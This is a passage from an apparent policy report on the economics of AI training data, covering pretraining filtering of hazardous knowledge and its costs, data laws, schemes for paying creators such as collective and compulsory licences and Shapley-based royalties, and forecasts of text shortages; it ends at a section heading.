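O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the largest models whose size is public, with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The keyword list alone removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents. The review took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run used 80 graphics chips for a day and a half, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour.

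They saw no loss of unrelated ability, but *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the same work, reports that the strictest filter slightly lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge. A milder filter avoided this.

Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general tests did not fall significantly. The classifier that did best in preliminary tests needed too much compute to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller one.

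These results leave out part of the cost of removing documents. Chen and colleagues replaced the documents they removed with others from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues trained again on some of the remaining text. Replacing documents costs almost nothing for general web text, but it would cost more for a specialist dataset, where the removed documents might be a large share of everything available.

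#### Measuring the loss in computing power

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a measure that converts easily into money. They find the point in the unfiltered model's training at which it was as good as the filtered model is at the end. Their compute ratio is:

compute ratio = training the unfiltered model needed to match the filtered one ÷ all the training it received

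For filtered models with 800 million parameters, the ratio on general text was 0.99, so filtering reduced general ability by as much as a 1% cut in the training budget would. If the same ratios held for a hypothetical training run with $100 million of computing, the developer would lose general ability equivalent to about $1 million of computing and pay about $830,000 to screen the data.

Filtering costs much more if the developer wants to sell the removed ability to customers it trusts. Roland and colleagues wanted five versions of a model, each with different sensitive subjects, which would require five training runs with filtering. In the example, those runs would cost $500 million instead of $100 million. They instead trained a single model with a small detachable module for each sensitive subject, so the developer can switch off the modules that a customer shouldn't have. This model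 performed about as well as five filtered models for the cost of one run.

General ability is only part of what a filter can damage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter took out only the biology articles, and a strict one also took out medicine, chemistry and earth science. They gave every model the same amount of training and expressed the results as changes in effective computing power:

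| | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as history and culture | 10% gain | 15% gain |
| Neighbouring sciences | 7% loss | 67% loss |

General knowledge improved because the model spent its training on fewer subjects. Neither filter would hurt a company that sells a shopping assistant, and either might help it, but the strict one would ruin a product sold to chemists. A regulator that looked only at average test scores would conclude that the strict filter did no harm.

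More precise filters reduce this damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from documents instead of deleting whole documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their method preserved more knowledge of biology than document deletion did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model had as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to using only 1/30. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced knowledge of biology and did not affect less related subjects.

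Precise filtering depends on good labels. Shilov and colleagues note that one of O'Brien's filters caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. When Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, filtered models kept a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were not supposed to learn. Labelling is even harder outside English, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that whether a document is harmful often depends on context.

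None of these experiments used a model as large as those companies now sell. Roland and colleagues found that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering removed the unwanted knowledge more thoroughly while the loss elsewhere stayed small. The trend is encouraging, but the 1% is an estimate from small models, and a regulator would need further tests before using it in an impact assessment.

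Someone also has to decide what counts as hazardous. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same methods let a government suppress information it dislikes. Filtering a public dataset would also change other developers' models without their knowledge. A low cost of filtering makes the risk of censorship more serious, since censorship would also cost little.

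### Copying and synthetic data

A stronger objection to data rules is that anyone who has the removed data can put the knowledge back. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained biological models without one sensitive category of data. The models did worse on that category and about as well on everything else. Further training on the missing data restored the ability, and cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest model. They estimate that undoing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100.

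The low cost of using hazardous data undermines any rule that relies on price. The data would be worth a great deal to somebody planning harm, but the computing costs less than a restaurant meal for two, and a copy of the data may cost nothing.

Filtering is still much harder to reverse than removing knowledge after training, by more than a factor of ten in O'Brien's tests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained a model to be bad at medicine while it learned everything else. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the cost, a $100 attack would cost $2,000, which would still stop hardly anybody who had the text and the skill.

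The main barrier to retraining a model to do harm is getting the data and knowing how to use it. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may lack a suitable dataset or the expertise. This supports restricting access to the few most dangerous datasets through licences, security and customer checks. The argument applies mainly to models that anyone can download, because a company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse to let customers retrain it.

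Such a company still has to deal with documents that users supply. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions on the removed subject if the prompt contained the relevant paper. They point out that this can help a developer that controls access, because it could connect a filtered model to a sensitive library only for trusted users.

Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty, because a rule that follows data from writers to vendors to developers misses data that a developer's own model generates in private. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a model without a dangerous ability should be unable to generate training data that teaches it. They admit this argument fails for models outside the rules and for versions that exist before the developer adds safeguards. Gupta's toy rocket gives another reason to doubt their argument, because a model might combine harmless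 knowledge into hazardous training data.

Regulators can count the computing power used to generate synthetic data. This helps them oversee a developer producing trillions of words to replace web text, but not one producing a few thousand hazardous examples, which need very little computing. Data-efficient training methods also make oversight harder, because small, easily hidden datasets become more useful.

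### What the laws count

None of the main laws on AI training or bulk data uses the money value of data.

| Law | What decides whether it applies | What it requires | Effective from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Generality of the model, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Public summary of training content | August 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer revenue over $500 million | Safety framework and reports of serious incidents | 1 January 2027 |
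| US rule on bulk personal data | Number of people in the dataset | Ban or conditions on sales to certain countries | April 2025 |
| California's training data law, AB 2013 | Public release of a generative AI system | Public description of the datasets | 1 January 2026 |

The EU requires a summary of training content for all general-purpose models, with a longer deadline for those already on the market when the requirement took effect. Developers describe their main sources and give the amount of data in broad ranges. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include the size and quality of the dataset and the estimated cost of training. The law lists training cost as a way to estimate computing power, so even this assessment does not require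 anyone to value the data.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for their largest models. The final version uses revenue instead. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Revenue is easier to check than training costs because companies already report it to auditors and tax authorities, but it is less closely related to what a model can do.

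The American rule on bulk personal data shows how a law can account for danger without using prices. It restricts transfers to countries including China and Russia, with limits that depend on the type of data. It covers human genomic data on more than 100 people, health or financial records on more than 10,000, and some data about government personnel and sites in any quantity. Market prices would be unlikely to produce that ranking. Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took a similar approach. It set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

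This approach may suit training data better than a money threshold. A regulator could count documents or tokens, setting a low limit for a few sensitive subjects and none for ordinary text. It would still have to define the subjects, and few governments are ready to enforce such a rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for a group of tasks that includes data governance and supply-chain security.

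California's law comes closest to requiring developers to disclose what they paid for data. They must say whether they bought or licensed any of their datasets and roughly how many data points the datasets contain, but not the price. Adding the price would take only a small change to the law's text. But publishing it would help newspapers and authors in their next negotiation, so developers would presumably resist, and a regulator that wanted the figures would probably have to promise to keep them confidential.

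## Using data values to pay the people behind the data

Paying the people whose work trained a model requires deciding how much money there is to share, who may claim part of it, and how to divide it among them. Each decision needs different evidence.

The size of the pool depends on the total value of the data, unless a parliament sets it as a percentage of revenue, as it sets a tax rate. In a negotiation, the income approach gives the most a developer would pay, and both sides can cite published licence fees. If the aim is to compensate for harm, the relevant figure is the income that writers and artists have lost. As Coyle and Manley point out, attribution scores can't be used to set the size of the pool.

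Who is entitled to payment is a legal and moral question that valuation methods cannot settle. The claimants could be copyright owners, authors who have signed their copyright away, everyone whose words are in the corpus, or every citizen. Whoever runs a payment scheme will need records of who made and who owns each piece of data.

Dividing a pool of money among data sources requires only their relative values, since doubling every source's score would leave each share unchanged. Shapley values can therefore be useful here without being converted into dollar amounts, but so can cruder methods, such as counting words, counting how often a chatbot cites an article, or paying every source equally.

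### Who gets the money now

In most of the seven deals, out of 24, that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found to pay the original creators, it is fairly obvious whom to pay and how much. The buyer pays by the book, the track, the minute of video or the hour of work in five of them. (Their table marks an eighth deal, apparently because it counts the authors' settlement with Anthropic.)

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals, only six of which mention sharing revenue with creators. The proportion is lower than Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's, probably because news, academic and social media licences make up more of the list. Fifteen of the other deals have public prices, totalling $677 million. The only public payment to a creator among the six is $2,500, presumably the author's half of HarperCollins's $5,000 fee. Jia and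 colleagues write that documented royalties round to zero. But 57 of the 73 deals have no published price, so creators may be receiving more than has been documented.

Intermediaries collect the money mainly because they hold the rights. Employers usually own what their staff write, academic authors often sign their copyright over to a journal, and platforms rely on their terms of service. According to Jia and colleagues, Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts. If 50 million people (an invented number) had shared it equally, each would have received about $4.

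Intermediaries are also large enough for AI companies to deal with, and once a text has passed through a few datasets, nobody may know who wrote it. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% left out licence information. They add that these problems make each other worse, since creators who have sold their work outright for a lump sum have no reason to help keep the records accurate.

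Le Monde is the best-known exception. The French newspaper gives its journalists 25% of its revenue from deals with OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this to the union's bargaining power. French law probably helped too, since it entitles journalists to a share of what platforms pay for press articles. On the same terms, News Corp's journalists would receive $12.5 million of the roughly $50 million a year that OpenAI pays their employer. If there were 5,000 of them, a number chosen for illustration, each would get $2,500.

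*AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of the licences that owners can sell under the EU's opt-out rules. The fee goes to the copyright holder, often a publisher or a record label. The researchers consider two alternatives, a levy on AI and residual rights, which are claims to payment that authors keep after transferring their copyright. Residual rights would give authors in general something like what Le Monde's journalists got by bargaining.

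### One licence at a time, or one for everybody

Individual licences need no pool of money and no rule for dividing it. HarperCollins's deal works because a book is worth thousands of dollars to a buyer. If arranging a licence costs the two sides $200 in staff time, it makes sense to license a book worth $5,000 but not a newspaper article worth $57.

A collective licence spreads that cost. One organisation represents many owners, sells a single licence to all their works, and shares the fee by an agreed rule. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands and publishing platforms launched the Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit, in November 2026. Its first customer is Yahoo, which will pay for articles that its AI search engine, Scout, uses in its answers. When the collective was still called RSL, one of its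 representatives told publishers that an AI company could make one deal instead of 100,000, according to WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026). If each contract cost $200, making one deal would save about $20 million.

Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, according to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The amount is secret. The collective divides the fee among publishers according to how much of their content Scout uses and whether Scout credits them. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, quotes an example in which a publisher whose article was used only to check a fact might get less than the Associated Press would for detailed election results shown under its name. Digiday reported earlier that the collective would also keep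 a cut.

Yahoo can apply such a rule because its search engine has a record of the pages it has just fetched. A developer has no comparable record of which pages influenced a sentence written by a trained model. The collective has therefore started with the easier problem of paying for fetched pages. It pays publishers, so a reporter's share depends on the reporter's contract.

The main disagreement is over the size of the fee. Guaglione reports an estimate by Mather Economics, an analytics firm for the publishing industry, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. Mather's model uses the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic and the curves that relate model performance to the amount of training data. Those curves don't translate into dollars, so the range is a poor measurement, though publishers may still find it useful as an opening bid.

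### India's compulsory licence

A compulsory licence lets anyone use a work without the owner's permission, at a price set by law. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one for AI training in December 2025, in the working paper *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). The committee behind it rejected both the free exception for AI training that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

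The committee would let developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. Owners could not opt out, and they would have to register their works to be paid, as Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) explains. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). After that they would pay a flat percentage of the system's gross global revenue every year. The body setting the percentage would consist of senior officials, legal, financial and technical experts, and one representative each for the developers and the agency that collects the money, according to Legal Service India. Royalties would also apply retrospectively to companies that have already trained on Indian works, as BananaIP's *Use of copyright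 works for AI in India* notes.

This design does not require valuing any particular work. Its weak point is that the payment is based on global revenue. If India charged 2% of a developer's worldwide revenue and 19 other countries did the same, the developer would owe 40% of that revenue. A rate on revenue earned in India would avoid this but raise much less.

Legal Service India counts the plan's lack of an opt-out as a structural flaw. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), an Indian legal commentary published by SpicyIP, argues that the committee would create new legal rights without analysing the duties and liabilities that go with them. Open Future, a European think tank, likes the shift from asking permission for training to charging for commercial use, but objects that only copyright holders would benefit.

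The plan has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, and members said the committee had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In July the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using the news agency ANI's articles while ANI's lawsuit continues. The judge held, provisionally, that OpenAI's training did not infringe copyright, and wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. That is a good argument against thousands of separate licences, but not against the committee's plan, which would have one licence and one payment. However, if training is already legal without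 a licence, developers have no reason to accept a royalty unless parliament imposes it.

### Levies, formulas and dividends

A levy resembles a compulsory licence, except that the charge does not depend on whose work the developer used. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment since the 1960s because people use it to copy music, and collecting societies share out the proceeds without anyone checking what each buyer recorded. Open Future has proposed a similar levy for AI, charged as a percentage of revenue from deploying models. A government could spend the money on new journalism or public libraries instead of dividing it, and then nobody would need to calculate shares.

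Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, took the opposite approach and tried to work out exactly what each owner contributed to each output. They started with an image model trained on paintings by other artists, then trained a separate version of it further on each combination of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. For each new picture, they calculated how likely each version was to generate it. The more an owner's works raised that likelihood, the larger the owner's Shapley value and share of the fee. Owners with a negative value received nothing.

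The shares were sensible. Most of the payment for a picture in Monet's style went to Monet, and the payment for a picture that blended styles went to the artists it drew on. In a similar test on text, medical abstracts received the largest share when the model generated a medical abstract, while proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

When the output had little to do with any of the owners' work, their shares came out nearly equal. Wang and colleagues find this reassuring because nobody gets a disproportionate amount. But the shares always add up to 100%, so four owners would split the whole royalty on a picture even if their work contributed nothing to it. The Shapley calculation cannot determine how much of each sale should go to owners in total, so someone has to decide that separately. Wang and colleagues accept that developers should keep a fraction to cover the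 cost of training.

They expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, because small sources would get tiny and noisy shares. They also warn that owners could inflate their shares by adding other people's images or AI-generated ones to their collections. To save money, they suggest measuring only a small sample of sales. Later work has reduced the computation required but has not solved the problem with small sources. Tamine and colleagues found that the values of these sources shrink towards zero as the number of contributors grows. Jia and colleagues propose a market that uses small experiments to predict how useful a dataset would be for a particular task, and software that logs where every item came from so that the money can reach its makers. They say that nearly every component is still an open research problem.

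A dividend pays everyone the same amount, on the view that a model learns from a whole society's writing and speech. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982, and in 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" without saying how it would work. Wührl and colleagues note that OpenAI has pointed to some version of universal basic income as part of the prosperity it expects from AI. A basic income of $1,000 a year for 300 million people would cost $300 billion, far more than any data royalty discussed here.

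### One billion dollars, divided three ways

Suppose AI developers earn $50 billion a year in a country of 300 million people, and the government takes 2%, or $1 billion. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An equal dividend would give each person $3.33. If the money instead went to the owners of 10 million registered works, they would get $100 per work.

Paying by measured contribution takes more steps. The agency cannot feasibly measure 10 million works separately, so it sorts the corpus of 15 trillion words into books, news, forums and everything else. These four groups can be combined in 15 ways, and training a small test model on each combination costs $2 million, or $30 million in total. Full-size models would cost $100 million each, or $1.5 billion in total, which is more than the pool. Based on the resulting Shapley values, 20% of the money goes to books, 10% to news,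 15% to forums and 55% to the rest. Within each group, the agency divides the money by word count. Books contain 500 billion words, news 400 billion and forums 5 trillion.

| Recipient | Per person | Per work | By measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has published nothing | $3.33 | $0 | $0 |
| Forum member with 100,000 words of unregistered posts | $3.33 | $0 | $3 |
| Novelist with ten novels of 90,000 words | $3.33 | $1,000 | $360 |
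| The newspaper archive, if each article counts as a work | $0 | $20 million | $40,000 |
| Cost of running the scheme | $90 million | $50 million | $80 million |

The running costs assume that each payment to a person costs 30 cents and that checking who owns each work costs $5. The last scheme's costs cover the same ownership checks plus the tests. The dividend would cost much less if the tax office already had everyone's bank details. The measured scheme would cost more than the table shows if it tried to find millions of forum members and pay them $3 each.

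Most people do best from the dividend because they have published very little. The per-work rule favours whoever owns the most items, so payments depend heavily on what counts as an item. If the whole newspaper archive counted as one work, its owner would get $100 instead of $20 million. The rule could also be abused, since a language model can write an article for a few cents and the scheme would pay $100 for it.

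Paying by measured contribution favors text that is scarce and useful on the chosen test. News gets 3.75 times as much per word as it would if every word in the corpus counted equally, so the archive receives $40,000 instead of about $10,700. A different test could change that result completely, but imprecise measurement matters much less. If the true share for news were 8% or 12%, the archive would get $32,000 or $48,000, a small difference compared with the gap between the three rules.

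### What the payment is for

People who want to pay for training data disagree about why, and the reason affects how payments should be set. In the late 2010s the economist Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and others argued that data should count as labour. In their view, data is work that AI depends on, though companies treat it as a by-product of using free services. Paying for it, they argued, would give people a share of the gains from automation and a reason to supply better data.

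One objection to paying people for their forum posts is that they did not write them to sell, and have usually already got what they wanted from them. A payment of $3 a year is also too little to make anyone write better posts.

The comparison with labour still holds despite these objections, because wages don't follow measured contributions either. Nobody calculates how much of a car factory's revenue each welder earned. Unions and employers negotiate a pay scale, partly under the threat of a strike. So the strongest version of the argument is that the people behind the data should organise. Wührl and colleagues support bargaining by coalitions of creators, and Le Monde's journalists got their 25% this way, without any attribution. Forum members would find it much harder to strike, since developers already have copies of what they wrote.

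Payment for past work and payment for future work have different justifications. Paying for a novel published in 1998 can't cause anybody to write it, so the case for paying rests on fairness, or on harm if the model now competes with the novelist. To work as an incentive, payment has to be tied to new work. If 500,000 of the 10 million registered works came out this year and only those qualified, the $1 billion would pay $2,000 each instead of $100, which might influence what some people write. Paying for old work could also encourage new work, since writers who see developers take the last generation's books without payment will plausibly expect the same treatment. But this argument supports a predictable rule from now on more than it supports back pay.

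Writers also want more than money. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence may satisfy some financial motives without detailed attribution, but someone building a reputation as an expert needs readers to see their name. Yahoo's collective partly serves both motives by paying more when Scout credits a source.

### Who should own data that everyone can use

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, asked who should own data, which is nonrival, meaning that many people can use it at once. If a thousand hospitals can train on the same scans, society loses something when only one of them does. In their model, a firm that owns its customers' data hoards it for fear that selling it will help a rival make a better product and replace the firm. Consumers who own their data don't have that fear, so they weigh the loss of privacy against the money and sell to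 many firms. Jones and Tonetti found that consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome.

VoxEU's *Consumers should own their data* also describes a case in which a government bans data sales between firms to protect privacy. Each firm could then learn only from its own data, and the benefits of sharing would disappear.

The result is a serious argument for giving rights to individuals and against exclusive deals. But Jones and Tonetti were thinking of data that a company collects about its customers, such as location histories, medical records and driving data, whereas a novelist's book is already for sale to anyone. Unlike the firms in the model, many publishers and platforms also license the same text to several AI developers. The developers are more likely to hoard data, since they keep user conversations and their own test results private.

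Individuals would also need an easy way to sell. Someone who owns $3 worth of forum posts will not spend an hour reading licence terms, so personal ownership would probably lead back to a collective that sells on everyone's behalf. *Is data nonrivalrous*, a reply from the American research centre CGO, adds that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. If data loses much of its value as rivals acquire it, spreading it widely is still good for the public but earns its owners less than the theory suggests.

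### Would paying entrench the largest developers?

A common argument against compulsory payment is that only the largest companies could afford it. This is a strong argument against fixed fees. A $50 million annual licence is a minor expense for a company with tens of billions in revenue, but a start-up with $5 million in revenue could not pay it. If ten publishers each charged that much, very few companies could afford to develop AI.

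Charging a percentage of revenue solves most of this problem. At 2%, a start-up with $5 million in revenue owes $100,000 and a company with $30 billion owes $600 million. The collective that licenses Yahoo's content charges a higher percentage as the licensee's revenue grows, and its co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione that the aim is to leave room for new companies. Under the proposal from India's committee, developers would pay nothing until their product is on sale. Minimum payments would reduce the benefit to small companies, and Digiday reported that the collective was considering them.

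Some costs don't depend on the rate. Every developer would have to document its sources, report its revenue and perhaps defend both to an auditor, and small firms have fewer people to do this work. A percentage of revenue also takes money from companies that are making losses, as many AI developers are. Exempting developers with revenue below, say, $10 million would protect most start-ups and reduce the pool very little.

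A rule that applied only to future training would also charge newcomers for what established developers got free when they trained their early models. India's retrospective royalty is meant to cover that earlier training too. A charge on revenue from any model now on sale, regardless of when it was trained, would have much the same effect and be easier to administer.

A developer that gives its model away is harder to charge because it has no revenue to tax. Other companies may earn a lot from products built on the model, so the charge would have to fall on them, as it would under a levy on deployment.

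### What music royalties suggest

Songwriters have long faced this problem. Since 2021 a non-profit, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), has run a compulsory blanket licence that lets American streaming services reproduce almost any song. A panel of judges sets the rate, currently around 15% of a service's revenue with various adjustments. Each service's royalties are then divided mostly by number of plays. The services, not the songwriters, pay the MLC's running costs.

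Nobody in this system estimates what a song cost to write or how many subscribers would leave without it, yet the collective paid out nearly $700 million in blanket royalties in its first year and a half, according to The MLC's *Nearly $700M Has Been Paid*. By March 2024, it had paid out more than $2 billion.

It has had other problems. Disputes over the rate lasted so long that songwriters and publishers were owed nearly $400 million by the time the judges settled it, according to a news headline the MLC listed in February 2024. In 2021 streaming services handed over about $424 million in old royalties that had gone unpaid because the services couldn't match songs to their owners. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician with collecting over $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play AI-generated songs. A fund for training data would need a good register of who owns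 what, and someone to look for fraud, long before it needed better Shapley values.

The main weakness of the comparison is that a streaming service can count plays, while nobody can count how often a model uses a book it trained on. Music licensing has dealt with a similar problem. Bars and restaurants pay for a blanket licence but keep no list of the songs they play, so American collecting societies have long divided much of that money according to what radio and television play. An AI fund could similarly divide the payment for training by how often chatbots retrieve each source. This would pay too little for old novels, which people rarely look up, and favour news.

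Most of these schemes can run on agreed rules. A levy, a compulsory licence, a collective licence and a dividend each need a rate and a way of dividing the money, and the two sides can bargain over both with only rough evidence about value. Precise valuation is essential for a Shapley scheme that pays each owner for its own contribution, which looks workable for a few large owners but unworkable for millions. It is also essential in compensation for individual harm, where an illustrator who claims to have lost $40,000 of work has to prove it. A sensible fund might measure the contributions of a few broad groups every few years, as in the $1 billion example, and count words or citations within each group.

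## Using data values to forecast data shortages

Forecasters have so far predicted data shortages by estimating how many words of usable text exist and how fast developers' datasets are growing, then calculating when the datasets will be as large as the supply. Prices and spending could show whether a shortage of text would slow AI progress, which word counts can't.

### The forecast from quantities

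The best-known forecast is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised June 2024), which predicted that language models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates the amount of text on the indexed web from the size of Google's index, which it puts at 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Each of these numbers is uncertain, and simulating the uncertainty gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

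Much of that text is junk, and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) judged that developers could use 10–40% of it without harming their models. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, which they treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples that amount, the effective stock is 306 trillion. Their summary gives about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

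On the demand side, the largest datasets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate it takes 3.9 years to get from 10 trillion to 300 trillion. They averaged this trend with a projection from computing power, which relies on a rule of thumb that a developer gets the best model for its computing budget by using 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a budget of C operations calls for this many tokens:

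D = √(20C ÷ 6)

Under this rule, data grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer with 100 times the computing power would want 10 times the text.

Developers often depart from the rule by training a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that doing this moderately would bring the date forward to 2027, and doing it to an extreme degree would bring it forward to 2025.

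### How the forecast has held up

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, half of them from books, papers and similar sources. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could work better than those sources, and that repeating text in training did little harm. The estimated stock rose about thirtyfold, but the predicted date moved only from 2024 to 2028.

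When demand for data grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock of data has little effect on the forecast date of a shortage. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, a tenfold error in the stock shifts the date by 2.6 years. The growth rate matters much more. If datasets grew by half each year, a thirtyfold increase would take more than eight years instead of about four.

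Growth now looks slower than the forecast assumed, at least among developers that disclose their figures:

| Year | Forecast trend (trillion tokens) | A large disclosed training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 18 (Alibaba's Qwen2.5) |
| 2025 | 24 | 36 (Alibaba's Qwen3) |
| 2026 | 58 | Over 32 (DeepSeek-V4) |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's database, and the 2026 figure from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Other reports from August 2026 describe smaller runs. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion tokens for a model focused on Korean, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) gives 23.5 trillion. Its developers trained twice on a carefully cleaned collection of 1 trillion tokens, but drew most of the rest as fresh samples from a larger corpus. They chose to repeat their best text, which suggests that good text is scarcer than text in general.

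From Qwen2.5 to DeepSeek-V4, growth was about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, developers would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2033, just after the forecast range. If growth returned to 2.4 times a year, they would get there in early 2029.

The slowdown is uncertain. Epoch AI's database puts average growth in language datasets at 3.7 times a year, but that average goes back to 2010. The database also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion tokens, which would be half the stock, but it lists a smaller model released the same day at 23 trillion. The larger figure is probably an estimate from computing power and deserves little weight. More importantly, the companies with the strongest models don't publish their dataset sizes, which could be much larger than DeepSeek's.

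Even a real slowdown would not prove that text is running out. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. By the square-root rule, data should then have grown about 2.2 times a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that developers instead ran out of chips and found cheaper ways to improve models than making the initial training run bigger. Using 100 times as much computing power as GPT-4 would have taken about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months, when OpenAI had around 500,000 chips of all kinds.

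Counting tokens can't settle which explanation is right, because a shortage of text and a shortage of chips both produce datasets that stop growing.

### What prices and spending add

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output. If data became a bottleneck, developers would bid up its price and spend a growing share of their budgets on it. In a note to their 2024 summary, Villalobos and colleagues write that AI laboratories had until then spent far more on computing than on data, and that they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

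The share of spending is useful because it depends on how easily computing power can take the place of data. To see why, start with a production function, which is a formula for how much output a set of inputs produces. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose that economists should write AI production as a function of capital, labour, data and technology, but they don't commit to a formula. The usual choice for two inputs has a constant elasticity of substitution:

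Q = [a × D^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Q is the quality of the model, D is data, C is computing power, and a is the weight on data. The elasticity of substitution between data and computing power is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). An elasticity of 2 means that when data becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, developers use 2% more computing power per unit of data.

If a developer pays for each input what the last unit of it adds to the model, its spending on data is proportional to a × D^ρ and its spending on computing to (1 − a) × C^ρ. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the two shares:

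data share ÷ compute share = (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (D ÷ C)^ρ

Now suppose computing power doubles while the amount of data stays the same, so that D ÷ C halves:

| Elasticity | ρ | Price of data relative to computing | Data spending relative to compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 32 times as high | 16 times as high |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |
| 1 | 0 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
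| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Down by 29% |

The relative price of data rises in every row, so a rising price shows only that data has become scarcer relative to computing power. The elasticity determines whether this scarcity holds AI back, and the spending ratio shows whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

The difference matters more as computing power grows. If the two inputs have equal weight and start at the same level, doubling computing power improves the model by 33% when the elasticity is 0.5, and no amount of computing power could more than double the model's quality. When the elasticity is 2, the first doubling improves the model by 46%, and further increases in computing power can raise its quality without limit.

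### Why the test is hard to run

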